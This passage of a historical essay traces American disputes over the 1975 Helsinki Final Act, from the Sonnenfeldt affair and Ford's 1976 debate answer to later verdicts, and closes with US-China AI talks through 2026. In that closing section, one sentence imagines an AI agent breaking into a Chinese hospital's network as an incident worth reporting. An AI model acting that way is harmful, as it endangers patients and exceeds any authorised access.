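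Elliot Richardson, the US ambassador in London, doubted that the plan could work at all. He asked how a Soviet system that could not share power at home could loosen its relationship with its neighbours, or let them develop faster than it did. Sonnenfeldt conceded that "the key to it is in Moscow".

He also defended the Final Act, though he had never been enthusiastic about the Conference. He said the Act recognised a need for change and contained nothing about Soviet hegemony. He could not understand why the American press had called it a concession to Brezhnev, and described the quarrel as "a self-inflicted wound".

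### How the leaked summary was read

On 1 February 1976 the State Department cabled a secret summary of the talk to its European posts. A copy is in the *Eastern Europe* folder of Ford's counsellor Jack Marsh, at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The summary repeated the sentence about an organic relationship but dropped the next one, about Finlandization, presumably to avoid offending the Finns. Without Finland as an example, readers could easily take "organic" to mean that Eastern Europe should grow together with the Soviet Union.

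The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak read it that way in the *Washington Post* on 22 March, the day before the North Carolina primary. Their column was headlined "A Soviet-East Europe 'Organic Union'", though Sonnenfeldt had not used the word "union". The phrase "Sonnenfeldt doctrine" soon followed, and "all the doors of hell opened in Washington", according to Brookings' *The Sonnenfeldt Doctrine that wasn't*.

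The State Department's spokesman, Robert Funseth, made things worse that day. He said the policy described in the column was not American policy and that the United States did not accept "the domination of Eastern Europe by anybody". Reporters asked repeatedly whether the quotations were accurate, but he would not say. He said he was repudiating the column but not Sonnenfeldt, which led people to suspect that Sonnenfeldt had said exactly what the column reported. One of the answers aides drafted for Ford had him admit that he had not yet studied the cable.

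Kissinger told a House committee on 29 March that the United States rejected a Soviet sphere of influence in Eastern Europe, although it did not want to encourage an uprising that might cause enormous suffering. "There is no Sonnenfeldt doctrine," he said. Two days later, Reagan gave his own version of the doctrine to a national audience.

The *New York Times* printed the summary on 6 April, and Sonnenfeldt went to the department's daily briefing to answer questions. He accepted the printed text as "a reasonable though very compressed version" of the discussion. He said he had used "organic" to mean a relationship that tolerated independence and national identity, rather than one based on force and repression. He said "union" and "incorporation" were other people's words and meant the opposite. The transcript is in Ron Nessen's folder of press papers, also titled *Eastern Europe*, at the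 Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

Reporters then asked how this differed from accepting a sphere of influence. Sonnenfeldt said Washington rejected an exclusive sphere, but that the Soviet Union was large and nearby and no one could move the smaller countries. He regretted the word "organic" and promised to send it "to the same place" as certain other words about Soviet relations. Everyone laughed, because Ford had recently stopped using the word "détente".

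The full notes support Sonnenfeldt's explanation and show that Reagan had reversed his meaning. Reagan also joined two separate passages. He quoted Sonnenfeldt as saying that the Eastern Europeans' desire to break out of the "straitjacket" threatened the world with war, but Sonnenfeldt had blamed their unnatural relationship with the Soviet Union. Still, conservatives, and émigrés who wanted Soviet troops out of Budapest, had good reason to object to what Sonnenfeldt actually said. He expected strong Soviet influence to last, warned the West against an "excess of zeal", and thought that the change he wanted might otherwise take a hundred years.

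The leak also embarrassed governments in the region. According to *The Sonnenfeldt Doctrine* (2017), a Polish study, speculation about it was awkward for the authorities in Warsaw because they claimed to govern a sovereign country.

In American politics, the doctrine and the Final Act were soon conflated. *Ford's Position on Eastern Europe*, an attack on Ford on the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly's website, claims that the Helsinki agreement "involved the Sonnenfeldt doctrine". Ford had signed the Act more than four months before Sonnenfeldt spoke in London, but to people who already believed that Helsinki had given Eastern Europe away, the leaked cable seemed to confirm it.

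### The platform plank

The Republicans met in Kansas City in August with the nomination still in doubt. Reagan's supporters proposed adding a plank titled "Morality in Foreign Policy" to the party platform. The plank praised Solzhenitsyn as a "great beacon of human courage and morality" and commended his message that Americans should have no illusions about tyranny. It said that agreements "such as the one signed in Helsinki" must not take from people without freedom "the hope of one day gaining it". It opposed undue concessions and one-sided favours in pursuit of détente, and rejected secret agreements "hidden from our people".

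Delegates knew the plank was aimed at Ford and Kissinger, though it named neither. Ford had refused to meet Solzhenitsyn, signed the Final Act and kept Kissinger, who was known for secret diplomacy, as Secretary of State. In his memoirs, Ford called the plank a slick denunciation of his administration's foreign policy.

Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller wanted Ford to fight the foreign policy plank on the convention floor. His political advisers, including his chief of staff, Dick Cheney, thought he might lose. State laws and party rules required some Reagan supporters to vote for Ford's nomination, but those delegates could vote as they liked on the platform. On 17 August Ford's side had just won a close vote, 1,180 to 1,069, against a rule that would have forced him to name his running mate early. A defeat on foreign policy later that night could have undone that advantage.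 Ford let the plank pass on a voice vote, and the next night he won the nomination by 1,187 votes to 1,070.

The wording made this easier because it did not say that the Final Act had taken away anyone's hope, or call for the United States to withdraw. Ford could claim to agree with every sentence, and in June he had signed the law creating the Helsinki Commission. But he was now running on a platform that presented his own agreement as a cautionary example, and Carter could quote the platform against him.

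### The debate of 6 October

Carter led Ford by 33 points in July, after the Democratic convention, but by early October Ford had erased much of that lead. The second of their three debates, in San Francisco, was on foreign policy, which should have favored a sitting president over a former governor of Georgia.

Max Frankel of the *New York Times* asked Ford whether the Soviets were getting the better of the United States. As one example, he said that at Helsinki the United States had "virtually signed" an agreement accepting Russian "dominance in Eastern Europe". Ford's aides had expected this. According to History News Network's *The President Who Deserves the Credit for Reviving Presidential Debates*, they had prepared a denial "that my policies accept Soviet domination over Eastern Europe", and Ford had written "Sonnenfeldt Doctrine" in his notes.

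Ford began with the argument his staff had used against Reagan in April. He said that thirty-five states, including the Vatican, had signed the Final Act, and that he could not believe the Pope would have handed Eastern Europe to the Warsaw Pact. He mentioned that each side now gave advance notice of military manoeuvres. Then he said, "There is no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe," and that there never would be while he was president.

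Ford had been trained to say that the United States did not accept Soviet domination, the same wording Funseth had used in March. Ford left out the part about accepting it, and so made a false claim about Europe instead of stating American policy.

Frankel, whom *Time* described as incredulous, gave Ford a chance to retreat by asking whether he had understood him correctly. Ford replied that he did not believe the Yugoslavs, the Romanians or the Poles considered themselves dominated by the Soviet Union, and he called each of their countries "independent, autonomous". He was right about Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow in 1948. Romania was in the Warsaw Pact, but it had no Soviet troops and often pursued its own foreign policy. Poland had Soviet troops and a government that could not have survived without Moscow's support. Ford had visited all three countries in the summer of 1975.

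Carter said he would like to see Ford "convince Polish-Americans and Czech-Americans" that Poland and Czechoslovakia were not under Soviet domination, according to The Digital Journalist's *25 Years of the Presidency*. He also said that Helsinki might have been a good agreement at the beginning but that Ford had failed to enforce the third basket, and he complained that Moscow was still jamming Western radio. Reagan thought Ford should never have signed the agreement, while Carter was promising to make more use of it. Like Reagan, Carter brought up Sonnenfeldt, suggesting that Ford had just endorsed him. Sonnenfeldt had in fact told the ambassadors that Soviet military power was the main thing holding Eastern Europe together.

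### Six days to correct it

Ford did not see at first how badly he had answered. At a briefing after the debate, a reporter asked Brent Scowcroft, by then national security adviser, whether there were Soviet troops in Poland, and Scowcroft had to say yes. On 7 October, in Los Angeles, Ford said that the United States had never conceded Soviet domination and never would. He should have said this in the debate, but he still did not withdraw his answer. The next day he told a group of businessmen that Eastern Europeans did not expect Moscow to dominate them for ever, and added "if they are", which implied some doubt about whether Moscow dominated them at all.

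On 12 October Ford received leaders of ethnic organisations at the White House, as he had before going to Helsinki. He told them that he had not expressed himself clearly and that the Soviet Union did dominate Eastern Europe. A release that day (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1976) set out his record in the region and included his 24 September speech to the Polish American Congress and his July Captive Nations proclamation. One sentence on television had made it hard for Ford to draw on his long record of saying the right thing to these groups.

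The Sonnenfeldt affair also resurfaced during the campaign. According to a press report of 19 October, *Russians tighten hold on Eastern Europe* (Papers Past), the White House insisted that the official summary of Sonnenfeldt's remarks was inaccurate, although he had called it reasonable in April. The report added that nobody had tried very hard to deny that he had warned of a third world war, and the notes of the meeting show that he did.

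Viewers polled on the night of the debate were fairly evenly divided about who had won, with Ford a little ahead in his own campaign's survey. By the following evening, after a day of news reports about Poland, a large majority said Carter had won. Many people evidently had not noticed Ford's mistake, or had not thought it important, until journalists explained it.

The change in voting intentions was much smaller. In Gallup's national polls, Carter led by about eleven points at the end of September, six points both just after the debate and a week later, and five in late October. The last poll before the election put Ford one point ahead. Gallup did not interview in the days immediately before the debate, so Ford may have narrowed the gap further by then and lost ground after it. The figures suggest that his recovery stopped for about two weeks and then resumed.

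### How much Helsinki cost Ford

Snyder concludes that the controversy over the Final Act left Ford open to attack from both right and left, and contributed to his hard fight for the nomination and his defeat in November. She supports this with the history of the attacks but gives no data on voters.

Helsinki helped Reagan make his case in the primaries, but he could have made it without Helsinki, since he could also criticize Ford over Panama, Angola, the arms talks and Kissinger. Ford had also never won a national election, and many conservatives disliked his choice of Rockefeller as vice president. The Final Act's clearest effect on the nomination contest was the platform plank, which weakened Ford's authority somewhat but, as far as anyone can tell, lost him no delegates.

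The November election was so close that almost any cause could seem decisive. Carter won 50.08 percent of the popular vote, according to a book excerpt on LibraryAware, and 297 electoral votes to Ford's 240. He carried Ohio by about 11,000 votes and Hawaii by about 7,000. A switch of fewer than 10,000 votes across those two states would have given Ford the 270 electoral votes he needed, provided that the Republican elector in Washington State who voted for Reagan had voted for Ford instead.

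Ohio had large Polish, Hungarian, Czech and Slovak communities around Cleveland. If 300,000 of the state's voters were of Eastern European descent, a rough guess, Ford could have lost Ohio because two in every hundred of them changed their minds. But he would have needed to win another state as well as Ohio to be elected. Few Eastern Europeans lived in Hawaii, but Wisconsin, which Carter won by about 35,000 votes, had many Polish Americans. Ford still carried Illinois, Michigan, New Jersey and Connecticut, which all had large Eastern European communities. This makes a general revolt against him over Poland seem unlikely, though he might have won those states more easily without the debate.

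There are no reliable national figures on how these voters moved. A typical poll of 1,500 people included only a few dozen Polish Americans, too few to measure a shift of two or three points. Many of them had voted Democratic for decades, except for Nixon in 1972, so Carter would probably have won many of them back in any case.

Other causes of Ford's defeat affected far more people. His approval rating fell from about 70 percent to about 50 within weeks of his taking office, mainly because he pardoned Nixon in September 1974. Unemployment had peaked at 8.9 percent in May 1975 and fallen to 7.6 percent by February 1976, but it was rising again before the election. Reagan blamed the defeat partly on campaign money that he said the Democratic Congress had held back, and on the film *All the President's Men*, which was back in cinemas two weeks before the vote and reminded people of Watergate.

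Helsinki probably hurt Ford less than the pardon or the economy did. Most of the damage came from his attempt to defend the Final Act in a debate in October 1976, fourteen months after he signed it. He spent at least a week of a short campaign dealing with that answer while he was trying to catch up with Carter, and it undermined his claim to know more about foreign affairs than Carter did. The margin was so small that the answer may have decided the election, but so may half a dozen other things, and the evidence isn't good enough to separate their effects.

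## How the critics and their targets changed their judgement, 1977 to 2026

From 1972, Catholics in Soviet Lithuania secretly compiled the Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania, a journal of arrests, house searches and pressure on priests. After the signing, the Chronicle called Helsinki a "game played by the world's powerful" that had left millions bitter and disappointed. It said governments had dealt in oil, wheat and business and overlooked the suffering of nations. Lithuanians had not received the full text in their own language. The Chronicle thanked God for Solzhenitsyn, who had called the Final Act a betrayal.

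They then made use of it, promising to keep reporting how Moscow observed human rights "in the spirit and letter of Helsinki decisions", printing passages from the seventh principle, and noting that Brezhnev had signed for the Soviet Union.

### The monitors in Moscow

Yuri Orlov took the same approach in Moscow. Anatoly Shcharansky, a co-founder of Orlov's group, explained the idea at a press conference in May 1986, which The New York Review of Books printed. He said the 35 governments that signed the Final Act understood it differently, and the Soviet government tried to ignore the third basket. Orlov's friends thought that private citizens in different countries might agree on its meaning more easily and then press their governments to accept it. Orlov decided to set an example by collecting reports of violations from Soviet citizens. The members of his group, who all expected to go to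 prison, included Zionists, monarchists, Ukrainians and people close to the reforming communists of Western Europe.

The Soviet authorities had decided on their response before Orlov's group existed. In December 1975 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that the country had 860 political prisoners and that his officers had given "prophylactic" warnings to 63,108 people between 1971 and 1974. He concluded that the state would have to keep jailing dissidents despite foreign attention. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) includes his report and later ones on the group. The KGB thought the group could seriously damage Soviet interests because its documents undermined Moscow's claim to be carrying out the Final Act. The KGB arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in labour camps and five in exile.

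Later that month Vladimir Bukovsky testified before the Helsinki Commission in Washington. Moscow had released him in December, after he had spent 12 years in prisons, camps and psychiatric hospitals. He said the quality of agreements mattered much less than "how far Western countries are ready to insist on their fulfillment" (Bukovsky, 1977, *Vladimir Bukovsky's testimony on human rights in the USSR*). He agreed with Solzhenitsyn that Soviet leaders had never intended to keep their promises on human rights. But Solzhenitsyn had concluded that Ford should not sign, while Bukovsky wanted the West to use the agreement it had.

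He asked Western governments to raise violations at the coming review meeting in Belgrade, to demand that observers be let into camps and political trials, and to make trade depend on compliance. He also warned them against impatience, saying that the West tended to give up after a few failed attempts and that Moscow counted on this.

### How former opponents used the Act

Baltic Americans had failed to get a sentence about their countries into Ford's Helsinki speech. Baltic and other émigré organisations then supported the creation of the Commission in 1976, which gave them an official body in Washington that would put their evidence on record. In August 1979, 45 Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians living under Soviet rule signed an appeal for the publication of the secret protocols of 1939 and the restoration of Baltic independence. The Commission printed the appeal, with the signatures,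 in its hearings. In January 1983 the European Parliament passed a resolution supporting the appeal's demands.

The signatories had addressed their appeal to the United Nations, the Soviet Union, the two German states and the countries that had signed the Atlantic Charter of 1941. They made more use of an institution that Helsinki had produced than of the text of the Final Act.

American pressure at the review meetings grew too. President Carter sent Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, to Belgrade in 1977, and Max Kampelman, a Washington lawyer, to Madrid in 1980. By the Madrid meeting, legislators sat on the American delegation. The Helsinki Commission's *Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983) lists Senator Robert Dole, Ford's running mate in 1976, as the delegation's vice-chairman.

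The debates became franker but produced few new written commitments. The Belgrade meeting added none, and the Madrid meeting, by the Commission staff's own account, went only marginally beyond the Final Act. Meanwhile, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the Polish government imposed martial law, and Moscow allowed far fewer people to emigrate.

Robert Bernstein, the head of the publisher Random House, had played no visible part in the campaign against President Ford's trip. In 1978 he founded Helsinki Watch with a $400,000 grant from the Ford Foundation, which is unrelated to the president. The organisation campaigned for the imprisoned monitors, first by petitioning communist leaders and, when that failed, by turning to Western politicians and the press. Some people accused it of ignoring abuses by the United States and its allies, and in 1981 its founders set up a sister committee for the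 Americas. In 1988 these committees became Human Rights Watch.

Jewish organisations had worried in 1975 that the third basket carried no penalties, and some politicians later wanted penalties as well as publicity. In 1985 the Commission's chairman, Senator Alfonse D'Amato, a New York Republican, wanted the United States and its allies to freeze any expansion of trade and cultural agreements until Moscow complied, according to JTA's *D'Amato Opposes Expansion of Pacts with Soviets*. He spoke at an event with the Coalition to Free Soviet Jews.

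### Reagan's path

Reagan still opposed the Final Act in 1978. He said that the United States had "in effect" recognised Moscow's right to hold Eastern Europe captive, and that the Russians did not keep their promises. As president, he nevertheless kept Kampelman in Madrid and let the talks continue.

Reagan accepted the Madrid text in a statement on 15 July 1983 (Reagan Library, 1983). He said that his government had agreed to it, as Ford's had to the Final Act, "with no illusions about the nature of the Soviet Union". He argued that such agreements would be unnecessary in an ideal world, but that this was the best one attainable and set out a clearer code of conduct, to which the West would hold every signatory. The *Los Angeles Times* had made almost the same case for the Final Act in July 1975, when Reagan did not want Ford to go to Helsinki. The Madrid text also provided for talks on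 reducing the danger of surprise attack, so Reagan had a military reason to accept it as well.

On 27 May 1988, on his way to a summit in Moscow, Reagan spoke in Finlandia Hall, where Ford had signed the Final Act. He said that many people had told him it had not worked, but "I believe it has." He could point to more than 300 freed political prisoners, higher emigration and ten on-site military inspections under a later agreement. He also complained about divided families and religious persecution. When reporters asked about his change of view, his spokesman said the president "certainly believes the position he took today", according to the Los Angeles Times.

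Reagan never said he had been wrong in 1975. His view of the Soviet government had changed less than his view of the Final Act. He had always said that the Soviets broke their promises, and as president he found it useful to have those promises in writing. The bigger change was in Moscow, where Mikhail Gorbachev, in power since 1985, was releasing prisoners.

### Supporters who turned against it, and critics who never came round

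The years between the Belgrade meeting and Gorbachev's rise to power were the worst for people inside the Soviet Union. The authorities arrested about fifty members of the Helsinki groups. By 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still active there, including Yelena Bonner, Andrei Sakharov's wife. They dissolved the group that year after the authorities threatened a sick colleague. In 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet government had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity.

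Reagan had welcomed the Madrid document, but Shcharansky said that nothing had disappointed the prisoners more than its signing. They learned that the West had signed another agreement while dozens of monitors were still in the camps.

Around the tenth anniversary, a group of former Helsinki activists appealed to Western governments to declare the Final Act "null and void". They had drawn hope from the Act when American conservatives called it a surrender. In the appeal, a copy of which is at the National Security Archive, they wrote that they had done their best to make the Act serve peace and democracy, but that Moscow had turned it into a tool of repression. Several monitors had already died in prison. The activists thought the West had given up the link between security and human rights by continuing to cooperate while the arrests went on. A conservative president was by then learning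 to use the Act, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pressing Soviets on human rights*, a majority of the exiled Soviet monitors wanted to cancel it in 1986.

Bukovsky joined the call for cancellation, but he told the newspaper that he had known it would fail. He wanted to make the Act's defenders justify it, because they would then have to argue that it linked security, trade and human rights. He planned to answer, "Now go and formulate your policy according to this principle." He thought the West had made real concessions in 1975 on frontiers and on emigration, where it accepted family reunification in place of a general right to leave. In his view, Moscow had conceded the link between the baskets and the regular reviews, but these were worth something only if somebody used them. The link was looser than he suggested, since no clause required a government to suspend trade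 when another broke its commitments.

Bonner disagreed with the exiles. She said in New York that the Act gave governments a platform for discussing human rights with one another, and that the West should keep it and insist that every signatory carry out all of it.

Solzhenitsyn seems never to have withdrawn his verdict. Henry Jackson died in September 1983, before there was much to reconsider.

### What Ford, Kissinger and Gates said afterwards

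Ford did not list Helsinki among his achievements in his last State of the Union address, in January 1977. Twelve years after leaving office he called it "my finest hour", according to Snyder, and by 1991 he was "prouder than ever" to have signed.

Ford defended the Act at length in a speech in Helsinki on 1 August 1995, reprinted in Wolf (1995), *Commemorating 20th Anniversary of the Signing of Helsinki Final Act*. He said Soviet leaders had "unwittingly dragged a Trojan horse for liberty behind the Iron Curtain", and argued that the Act had freed the borders of 1945 rather than frozen them. He also quoted Margaret Thatcher, who admitted in 1990 that "we underestimated" its long-term effects.

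Ford slightly simplified the history when he said that American and West German negotiators had insisted on the peaceful change clause to answer criticism from Baltic and other ethnic groups. West Germany had made the clause a condition about a year before the Baltic American campaign. Ford's claim about borders fits Germany, which reunited in 1990 by agreement with its neighbours and the four occupying powers, but it fits the Baltic states badly because, in their view, no lawful frontier changed when they recovered their independence in 1991.

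But his statements before and at the signing show that he was already interested in human rights. His confidence that the Act would work came later.

Kissinger was more modest at a 2005 Helsinki Commission event, where he admitted that he had not originally believed the provisions would have the scope and impact they later developed. This admission is easier to trust than most retrospective verdicts because it did not flatter him and because his dismissive private remarks to Ford in 1974 and 1975 support it.

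Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff under Ford and later ran the CIA, wrote in 1996 that the Conference "provided the spark that kindled widespread resistance to communist authority". He had some reason to speak well of an administration he had worked for, but he also said that the results were very different from what people had expected at the time. In a passage that Richmond quotes, Gates gave most weight to people who had lived under communist rule and later led free countries. They are better witnesses on this point than American officials, though they had more opportunity to testify than the monitors who died in the camps.

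### Did the critics misread the text, or did their pressure make it count?

Snyder attributes the opposition largely to critics and the press misreading the text, and puts much of the blame on the Ford administration's silence. Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018), a history of the negotiations, supports this reading. Morgan argues that Western diplomats got most of the principles they wanted into the text, while Brezhnev accepted them to gain legitimacy. If Morgan is right, much of the agreement's value was already in the text when Ford signed it, and the critics were asking him to turn that value down.

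The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights clauses gained their force after the signing, as dissidents in the East and their allies in the West, including members of Congress, pushed reluctant governments to act on them. Thomas is not defending the critics of 1975, but someone could use his argument to do so. The critics' distrust of Soviet promises, and of Kissinger, helped to produce a permanent body that checked whether Moscow kept those promises. Ford also delivered his best line about promises at the end of a month of attacks.

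The order of events is a reason not to give the July campaign too much credit. Western European governments had put human rights on the agenda long before Americans began to protest in the spring of 1975. Lithuanian Catholics and Moscow dissidents were the first to use the text, for their own reasons. Millicent Fenwick, who had not led the opposition to Ford's trip, proposed the Commission after meeting Soviet families who could not emigrate. The former critics made their main contribution later, when they provided votes, organised support and cases for her bill.

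Soviet documents support the same conclusion, though only a few are relevant. Andropov wrote his alarmed report of December 1975 in connection with criticism from the French and Italian Communist parties. Moscow could more easily ignore American conservatives, who had always been hostile, than foreign communists.

Comparing the Final Act with another agreement gives the critics more support. In 1973 the Soviet Union ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty that included the right to leave any country. It was stronger on paper than the third basket, as Bukovsky pointed out, but it inspired nothing like the Helsinki groups. The comparison is imperfect because the covenant took effect only in March 1976. Still, it suggests that good wording was not enough to inspire such groups, and that the Final Act did so because of the review meetings, Brezhnev's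 own publicity and Western attention.

Western attention alone did little for individual prisoners. An émigré leader raised the case of the Ukrainian historian Valentyn Moroz with Ford in July 1975, but Moscow freed Moroz only in 1979, in an exchange for two convicted Soviet spies. It released Orlov in 1986 as part of a deal to settle another spy case, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. A reporter told Shcharansky and Bonner that emigration had risen only when Moscow hoped for trade benefits or an arms treaty. Shcharansky agreed that moral support had to come with political and economic pressure, and he praised Jackson's amendment. Bonner added that publicity mattered too, because Soviet leaders cared about their prestige.

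Historians would need Politburo records that tie particular concessions to particular kinds of American pressure to separate the two readings properly. Without them, the evidence best supports a mixed judgement. The critics were wrong about the text's legal effect, and keeping Ford at home would have gained nothing for Eastern Europe. Their distrust became useful once they stopped opposing the signature and began to demand compliance. They shared that work with people who had played no visible part in the 1975 campaign, including Bernstein and Orlov's group in Moscow.

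Historians still disagree about how much the Final Act contributed to the end of the Cold War, and Suri disputes that the Act was connected to the revolutions of 1989. Ford said in 1995 that nationalism, economic hardship and religious repression had been equally crucial.

### The fiftieth anniversary

American conservatives now often claim the Final Act as a success. The *Statement by the Press Secretary on the 30th Anniversary*, issued by George W. Bush's White House in 2005, said the Act had "helped lift the Iron Curtain". In 2025 the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* noted that in 1975 Moscow and much of the American right both thought the Soviet Union had got a good deal. CEPA, a Washington research institute, wrote that "judgments now are kinder".

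Yet the mistaken belief that the Final Act committed its signatories to accept Europe's post-war borders has outlasted the hostility to the Act. The signatories promised only not to attack or seize those borders. CEPA, in a summary it admits is crude, still describes the West as "recognizing the Soviet empire's frontiers" in 1975. *The Helsinki Accords*, a sympathetic account from the Sakharov Foundation, also says the signatories agreed to accept the borders.

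The anniversary was gloomy. According to oiip's *The Helsinki + 50 commemoration*, Finland had hoped to hold a summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the permanent body that grew out of the Conference, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made that impossible.

On 1 August 2025, Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican who chairs the Helsinki Commission, introduced a resolution with colleagues from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Foreign Relations Committee. *Senate Concurrent Resolution 20* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record, accuses Russia of a "clear, gross, and uncorrected violation of all 10 principles". It also commits Congress to the full implementation of the Act and to continued American membership of the OSCE. The Commission's leaders thus treat Russian violations as a reason to keep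 the agreement and press harder, as Bonner did with Soviet violations in 1986. The exiled monitors had wanted the agreement cancelled because of Soviet violations.

Lithuania's representative in Helsinki that day was less celebratory. In the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Statement at the Helsinki+50 discussions on the future of the OSCE* (2025), he called it "slightly far-fetched" to link the human rights movement that followed Helsinki with the Baltic human chain of 1989, when people joined hands across the three countries to demand independence. He wanted daily protests to Moscow over the killing of civilians, and he endorsed a proposal from young Crimean women for a permanent register of violations. He also warned that forcing Ukraine to surrender territory would damage nine of the Final Act's ten principles beyond repair. Lithuania now relies on the principle on frontiers for protection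 against Russia, although Lithuanian Americans feared it in 1975 because it seemed to protect Soviet conquests.

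## The American argument over AI talks with China, 2024 to December 2026

In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on the risks of artificial intelligence and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. As in 1975, an American president had made a political agreement with an authoritarian rival, but hardly anyone in Washington has asked Trump to call off the talks. Most critics worry that he might make concessions alongside them, especially on the advanced chips that companies need to train and run the most capable AI models.

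### From Geneva to the September summit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit in California the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. No second round followed under Biden, but in November 2024 he and Xi declared that humans should stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this fell short of a formal agreement.

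Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government explicitly mentioned technology in its official account, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the two countries "AI superpowers" on television and said they would discuss how to keep advanced models from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported.

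Officials held a first session just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as the countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held one in Geneva. The September session was the first under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had said in July it would be.

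The White House published the results late on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence". It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new term.

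Within a day, the two governments were giving different accounts of the agreement, though they differed only over a name. More seriously, as Berkowitz pointed out, nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would move forward in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet during an Asia-Pacific summit. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

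The presidents met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version could cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover little more than the decision to launch an attack.

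The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which version Xi accepted. Chinese state media reported that Xi spoke more generally of making sure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

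Trump made a broader announcement on 20 November, saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

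It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue promised for November, and neither government appears to have published results from one. The month's known outcomes were therefore an unwritten understanding on military AI and a promise of future guardrails. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who supports the talks

Much of the public support in Congress for talks has come from Democrats. On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using advanced models. Their letter, quoted at length in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, said that "AI technology is too powerful, and its risks too many" for the two countries to forgo such discussions.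 The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, a much larger step than anything the two governments have announced. A group of House Democrats had called for sustained dialogue five days earlier, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

Some Republicans also support at least holding talks. James Lankford of Oklahoma told Semafor after the May summit that he supported the administration's approach, "just so there is some kind of international agreement". *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong agreement and end a "reckless competition" in which people might lose control of AI.

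Other supporters want the two governments to slow AI development. Employees of AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recommended that the September talks define urgent safety concerns and find ways to share AI research. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, neither of which would depend on Chinese consent.

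The AI industry's best-organised campaign on China in 2026 was about what American companies may sell there, and the talks were a side issue. Many AI company leaders said in the autumn that governments around the world could play a crucial role in supervising AI, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. But industry groups representing the big AI companies and their suppliers were lobbying hard against bills to tighten controls on chip exports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was a notable exception.

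### Would talks give up the American lead?

In June 2026 a coalition of groups that favour export controls told the leaders of Congress that America's lead in AI was "real but fragile". They wrote that Beijing uses AI for mass surveillance and censorship, and that the United States and its allies should shape the technology's future (FDD Action, 2026). If the lead is as narrow as they believe, even a small transfer of knowledge could matter. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thought a channel with China would probably involve "intellectual property theft".

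Brookings answers that the dialogue is "not a negotiation at all". Each side would describe how it assesses and reduces a specific danger that both recognise, and keep the other informed. Bessent has similarly said that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". He also wants American laboratories to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

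This reply works well for the incident channel. An American official could warn Beijing that an AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital's network without revealing how anyone had trained the model. Private companies can also refuse access to their systems while governments talk. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, one of its most advanced models, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites.

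The reply is weaker for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected, because a developer can also use a good test for dangerous abilities to learn how capable its model is and where it falls short. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

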